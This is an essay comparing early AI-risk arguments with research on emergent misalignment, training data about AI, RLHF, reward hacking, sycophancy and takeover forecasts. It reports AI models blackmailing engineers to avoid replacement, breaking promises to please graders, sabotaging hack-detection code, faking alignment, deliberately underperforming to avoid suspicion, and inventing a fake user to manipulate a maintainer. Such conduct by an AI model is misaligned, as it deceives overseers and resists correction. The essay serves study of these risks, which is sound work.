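Early writers on AI risk worried that nobody could state human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them. Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. They wish for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. Wishing that she also survive would not be enough, because she might survive with terrible burns. Yudkowsky concluded that a complete description of what a person wants would be finite but long, and would not reduce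 to one value such as happiness. This complexity-of-value argument implies that a powerful AI with a simple goal would sacrifice whatever the goal left out.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had weakened this worry. He distinguished between an instruction that fails to capture what someone wants and an AI that is not motivated to follow the instruction. He read MIRI as having expected both problems to be hard. In 2017, for example, Soares described a scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said this was "pretty realistic" as depictions of AI go.

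OpenAI's GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought it mattered that anyone could ask for these answers, because developers might soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use the reply as a measure of human values that was about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

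Replying to Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the hard part is making an AI prefer those things, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes this harder. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, agreed that good language skills did not solve a major part of the problem. Another participant compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is easy to program but does nothing to control a superintelligence. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and would know too little about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI itself.

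One defender of MIRI's position explained why it might be harder to teach an AI good values than true beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry makes bad predictions, so training corrects it. But suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that pleasing its trainers is the best way to do that. It behaves exactly like an AI that shares their aims, so training has nothing to correct. A critic answered that trainers can include as many examples of good conduct as they like, so that bad values lower the AI's score just as false beliefs do. This is true of values that affect what an AI does during training, but the AI that wants to calculate pi would score well on all of those examples.

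The dispute was partly about who had said what, and MIRI's 2014 agenda gives each side some support. Soares and Fallenstein expected AI to learn human intentions from data, which fits MIRI's account, but they also treated value specification as a separate research problem, which fits Barnett's. Barnett's evidence counts against the idea of an AI that takes every instruction disastrously literally, but it does not settle whether a model that gives good answers will also act on them when it has a reason not to.

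MIRI was more clearly wrong about the order of events. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". One reader took this as a forecast that superintelligence would follow language within a few decades, which could still come true. Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only when it was almost too late to use that ability for alignment. Instead, researchers have had years to study models that understand moral language but are not superintelligent.

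### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad data could change a model's behavior far outside the subject of that data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests that were each answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

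*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in that experiment gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, since nobody could have picked those questions for their results. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

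Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training examples. A programmer who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious than one who writes them for a class. Fine-tuning on the first kind of example therefore moves the model towards the malicious characters it learned about in pretraining. The same reasoning covers a harmless case. Researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

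In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions made such answers rarer. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the damage from the insecure code.

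Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a model with 14 billion parameters read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this difference during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. This supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model had also already been through post-training, so the pattern may not have come from pretraining.

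Nadaf's results also complicate the original finding, because the harmless framing gave no protection in this smaller model. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a further explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

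These experiments may exaggerate what happens in ordinary development, because real training sets are much more varied. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect with data that people had written naturally. This data made models broadly misaligned only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

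### Does writing about AI shape AI?

In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when it learned that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now traces this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in these tests the model worked as an agent with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

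Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. This is good evidence that such text can improve a model's conduct, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the training might help whatever the cause was.

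Tice and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing the pretraining data. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one version's data and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

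| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, on scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. This writing includes research on AI safety as well as fiction, so early warnings about misaligned AI may contribute to the problem. But adding more bad examples had only a small effect on the scenarios in the middle column and none on the others. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues had generated about 2,800 good documents for each scenario in the middle column, so the model was trained on material close to the test itself.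 The fall from 40% to 6% on the other scenarios is better evidence that the effect generalized.

All four versions then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of self-fulfilling prophecy does not predict. The documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

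In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither. After training in reasoning, the copies still ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, though the gaps were smaller. The two sets of documents gave similar results on most conversation tests, and the three copies did not differ significantly on average on tests of agents. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have worked mainly by making the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

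### When background text conflicts with examples

Some training examples fit more than one motive, as in the case of the AI that wants to calculate pi. Background text might determine which motive a model adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

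Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented job in which an AI chooses ships for trading runs. One model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then practised on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship. When the charter and profit later pointed to different ships, each model usually followed the goal in the documents it had read, with the first following the charter 90% of the time and the second choosing profit 92% of the time.

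The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that put profit above the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it could still state the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. The case is artificial, but it supports Yudkowsky's distinction between what an AI can say about values and what it acts on.

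The documents also did little to teach rules that the examples never showed. In another test, every practice decision followed the charter, but two of its seven rules never came up. The larger model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones tested in the study. Still, the results suggest that developers cannot rely on a good description of an AI's character to make up for gaps or mistakes in later training.

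### Overlooked, or assumed away?

Bostrom recognised that a learning machine would need data and considered the supply a solved engineering problem. He was right that information would be plentiful, but he treated input as a source of knowledge and left the machine's motives to "suitable programming". The experiments with fine-tuning and added documents show that data can also affect motives, or at least conduct.

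He could hardly have foreseen the specific role that human writing would play. Training a network usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so each of Tice and colleagues' small models needed about 2 × 10^22 operations. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 would have taken nearly 500 years to perform them, so nobody could then have run the experiment that shows how much a model learns from text, including what it learns about AI.

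MIRI had less excuse by 2014, when it knew about deep learning and chose to set it aside. Its researchers took data seriously. Their example of an AI that learns to value happy-looking machines concerned ambiguous training data, the same problem that Baines and colleagues later studied. But MIRI's researchers did not foresee how much models would learn about people from ordinary text.

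## Did it overlook how models are trained to behave?

A model pretrained on enough stories can continue a text in the voice of an honest doctor or a swindler, and developers determine in post-training which of them will answer a user's question. Moravec expected robots to be trained in a similar way. In *Rise of the Robots*, he described "conditioning modules", programs that would reward a robot for working fast and punish it for hitting things, so that it came to repeat whatever had earned a reward. But he based his forecast dates on how fast the robots' computers would be, not on how well people could choose what to reward.

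### Learning from people's choices

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such judgements to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT.

They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to some of the 13,000 or so requests in the first training set. Training on these examples taught GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores have to predict people's choices:

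probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If A scores 4 and B still scores 1, the chance is 95%. Whenever a contractor chooses B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever had scored well. No person judged these answers. The reward model was a cheap substitute for the contractors, and it is reliable only on answers like the ones they had ranked. Training therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour:

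training score = reward model's score − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become 1,000 times as likely to give a certain answer. The penalty is then 0.69 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores that answer at least 0.69 points higher than the alternatives.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's share of the votes rose from 15% to 29% when its prompt included a few examples of good answers, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from GPT-3 not recognising what people wanted. InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. On tasks such as summarising a document, it added information that wasn't in the source 21% of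 the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, though it had no more knowledge. Most of the people judging it had also made the choices used to train it. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they acknowledged that their method aligns a model with a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

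### What a compute forecast leaves out

By OpenAI's figures, the extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Including it would hardly change a forecast based on training compute. Anyone ranking the models by parameters or pretraining loss would also have put the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT far below GPT-3, but the contractors preferred its outputs.

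Post-training makes a model more useful for the same compute, so it could be counted as algorithmic progress. But it also determines what the model tries to do, which effective compute doesn't measure because it is only an amount. With the same compute and algorithm, a developer could reward honest answers or profitable lies. Davidson's takeoff model is about the share of tasks AI can perform, which leaves open whether it will perform them as its users want.

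Cotra's 2020 report came closer than other compute-based forecasts to including the stage of training that shapes how models behave. Her model assumes that training takes more computing power when feedback takes longer to arrive, but it has no term for incorrect feedback, such as a high score for an answer that only looks good.

Compute-based forecasts were meant to predict models' abilities, not their behavior, as a defender can fairly say. But people used these forecasts to decide how urgent alignment was, and for that purpose behavior matters as much as ability.

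### When a program does the grading

Developers still use human preferences, but they now also train models heavily on tasks that a program can check. The program runs a model's code against tests, or compares the model's answer to a math problem with the correct one. It can grade millions of attempts, which lets developers put far more compute into this stage. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent gains in reasoning largely to reinforcement learning.

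An automated test checks only what its author thought of. Suppose a model has to write code that sorts a list, and the only test is the list 3, 1, 2. Code that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. If the model happens to try this, training strengthens the tendency to write such code.

Human judges have their own weaknesses. In 2017, when OpenAI first trained simulated robots on people's preferences, one robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the judges by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Language models trained on people's preferences often flatter users. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their own views, and that reward models learn this preference. The public noticed the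 problem in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

Reward hacking can also spoil developers' tools for finding misbehaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to question other models and find bad behaviour that the researchers had planted in them. They first rewarded it for how worrying its findings were, then for its results on the planted behaviours. Under these rewards, it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. It did much better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and some of the models investigated had no planted behaviour. Trained that way, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. Developers can therefore fix a bad reward if they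 can recognise bad work.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat, such as a command that makes a program exit and report success before any test has run. Then they trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

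The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point in training it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding those goals. Ordinary training from human feedback then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

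This resembles what happened when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and one of the remedies is similar too. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that exploiting a loophole with permission does not imply a dishonest character. Nadaf found that a similar framing gave no protection in a smaller model, so the remedy may not always work. Because Anthropic's researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks that were easy to cheat on, their study is evidence of what reward hacking can cause, but little evidence of how often it does so in practice.

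### Working for the grader

A model may produce good work because its users want it or because its grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the outside which reason applies. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two reasons by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, each favouring the behaviour it has learned the grader rewards, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

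They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often recognise that as a test. They also needed the two parties to disagree, because in early trials where the documents gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

The main subject was OpenAI's o3, or rather four versions of it saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

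| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late version reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. It decided to make the promise and break it, noting, "This is explicit deception." The early and late versions differed in a similar way in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

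Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed much less. The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that passed programming tasks by editing the tests. On one question of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in Redwood's version. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that Redwood had trained in the same way, it rose only from 2 to 15.

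The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. OpenAI adds safety training before it releases a model, so the results do not describe the released version of o3. In December, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a null result on a new model may only mean that the model did not absorb the documents' content. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

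### How an unrewarded habit spreads

A trait can become common without anyone rewarding it, if it tends to occur in attempts that succeed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track natural selection. In its simplest form:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance between trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. In ten of them it reasons about what the grader will check, and eight of those succeed. Half of the other 90 succeed. If training simply copied the successes, this trait would appear in 8 of the 53 successful attempts, so its frequency would rise from 10% to 15%. After ten such rounds it would be 92%. In a small artificial example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirms that a trait absent from the reward function becomes more common when it accompanies good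 actions and less common when it accompanies bad ones. A trait that never appears in any attempt cannot spread, which is one reason it matters what a model learned in pretraining.

The variety of training tasks may determine which traits a model develops. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring how strongly training reinforces different traits. It predicts that with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in 1% of its training, whereas working out what the grader wants might help with all 100.

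An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests the same conclusion. In it, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on more varied tasks. An agent that always runs to the right because the coin was always there will stop once some of the coins are on the left. But more variety may not correct a model that aims for high scores from the grader, because it will adapt to the new tasks and keep scoring well. More varied safety training did help in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, so the effect of variety probably depends on what is varied and how good the graders are.

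None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. If developers can get a model with good motives to score about as well as one that chases reward, training will favour reward-seeking only slightly.

### What early writers predicted

Reward hacking is older than the literature on AI risk. In the early 1980s, the program EURISKO rated its rules of thumb by how useful each had been. Douglas Lenat, who wrote it, found that one new rule had a rating close to the maximum. The rule looked for valuable discoveries by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers.

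In 2001 Bill Hibbard, who later criticised Kurzweil's treatment of AI risk, proposed a design very close to training from human feedback. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned as the values of more powerful ones. Yudkowsky objected in his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In today's terms, he was arguing that a reward model is accurate only on examples like those it was trained on, and that a strong enough optimiser will produce cases unlike them. Developers guard against the same problem on a much smaller scale by penalising a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour during training.

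Soares's computer that seizes its own score and the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were imaginary. In December 2016, OpenAI reported a real case. An agent playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. It never finished the race but scored about 20% higher than human players.

The prediction that machines will exploit a flawed measure of success has come true many times, but early writers were less accurate about how it would happen. Soares described a computer that was built to maximise its score and so planned from the start to seize control of that score. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, even if the model, like the boat, has no notion of reward. In this respect the first hacks were more like EURISKO's lucky rule than Soares's computer. The late versions of o3 are closer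 to what he described, since they reasoned about the grader and changed their behaviour to suit it, but they acquired this tendency gradually in training.

The hacks also came from systems much weaker than the ones early writers had in mind, so developers had years of practice on failures that did little damage. Today's models also often know that they are cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests in which a Claude Mythos model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Yudkowsky's genie, by contrast, does what it was literally told. I also know of nothing in the early texts like the way cheating on programming tests spread to sabotage.

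Two years after her compute-based forecast, Cotra came closest to describing the mechanism that Højmark and colleagues measured. In her 2022 essay "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover", she imagined a company that trains a very capable model with human feedback on many kinds of task. Because people sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood over an awkward truth, the model scores best by working out what will earn a high rating, which she called playing the training game. Someone who took compute very seriously could also see the dangers of post-training, but Cotra had to work them out in a separate essay because her compute model would not have revealed them.

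### Cooperative models and a warning

Post-training has worked better than many people in the field expected. Researchers at MIRI told Christiano that aligning AI built with existing methods was probably infeasible, yet developers have used those methods to make models that usually do what people mean. What models learn in post-training also carries over to new situations. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its post-training data, and it could answer questions about computer code. When researchers have caught a model gaming its reward, they have often found a fix.

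Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, is much more pessimistic. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would be very high even then.

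His reasons start from the failures described above. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, called training from human feedback a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for getting a high score, not for actually helping anyone. Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project and invented a fake user to win over the project's maintainer. Hinton added that people will find it harder to judge a system's work as the system becomes more intelligent than they are. The fixes that have succeeded so far all relied on someone noticing that the work was bad.

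Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements, without a calculation that others could check. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, he put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. So he does not think superintelligence would automatically lead to a takeover. He also expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to keep helping for the next few generations of models. After that, he thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while improving one another.

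Someone impressed by how cooperative today's models are could accept nearly all of this and still worry much less, depending on how long a few generations of models take to build. If each takes a year, researchers have several years to find better methods and new models to test them on. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Christiano thinks it may, those generations could pass in months.

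## Did it overlook how AI would be released and used?

In the single-project scenario that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made famous, the project would have no customers and no earlier version on the market, so most people would first encounter advanced AI when it was too late to do much about it.

Developers have instead released AI in many small steps while competing with one another. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By September 2026 it was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap", and a month later Alphabet said that more than a billion people used Google's Gemini app each month.

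Some early writers did expect a market, or at least competition between projects. Moravec thought companies would sell simple robots and improve them, which is much closer to what happened. Bostrom allowed for several projects if takeoff was slow, and Hanson, in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, expected the whole industry to advance together. But that debate was about whether one project would pull ahead of the rest, so they had little reason to ask how a product would change once millions of people had rated it.

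### How users train the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users affect later versions of a model. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Before a release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the new version.

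OpenAI gives each reward signal a weight, and reinforcement learning strengthens the answers with the highest total. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for popularity. With these invented numbers, the totals are:

| Weight on quality | Weight on popularity | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
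| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The frank answer scores higher until popularity counts for more than a third of the total. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody at the company wanted it.

The ways people use AI also change. By 2025 many users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had seen less of a year earlier. A developer who tests a new model only on last year's uses can therefore miss the most important ones.

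### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

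The new version did more than pay compliments. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally gave good results.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers worried more about a change in tone than about flattery, though some said the model "felt" slightly off.
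- People in the A/B test seemed to like it.

Researchers at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI gave more weight to its good test results and released it. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win that approval, so a flattering model would do well in both training and the test.

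OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It also said it should have treated a model's personality as a possible reason to stop a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results looked good.

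Yudkowsky feared that people would get only one critical try at aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI corrected a fault in GPT-4o within a week, but only because the fault showed up within days and the company controlled every copy of the model.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Some harms may take months of conversation to appear. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks.

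Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, arguing that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. They want damages, penalties and court orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values, so a consumer protection case now includes an old worry about AI takeoff.

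OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

These are allegations, and it is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a person's crisis or merely accompanied it. But with so many users, even rare harms are important. If a model seriously harmed one in a million of its 1.2 billion weekly users each week, that would be 1,200 people a week. A one-week trial with 10,000 people would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing even one such case.

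A forecast of computing power cannot predict this kind of harm, because the harm depends on how many people use a model, how long they talk to it and how vulnerable they are. A more capable model might cause less of it, if its developer trained it to disagree with people when they are wrong.

### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes an open model, anyone can download its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and run the model on their own machines. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies.

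On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use software that directs AI agents to search computer systems for weaknesses. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or buy access to other companies' models from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

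The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness, and said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But attacks had become cheaper and faster, because AI agents search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are easy to detect for now, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

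Restricting the best models gives defenders only limited time. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive with Opus 4.5 on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Moravec's reasoning about cheap machines also applies to criminals. Predicting misuse requires knowing both what the best AI system can do and what a thousand dollars of AI can do. Moravec's graphs of computing power per dollar are more relevant to the second than a forecast of the largest training run is. But the graphs do not show who will have access to the software or how many organisations will leave their systems unprotected.

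### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers also run many copies of a model as a team, with each agent building on the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, counting each model session once per round.

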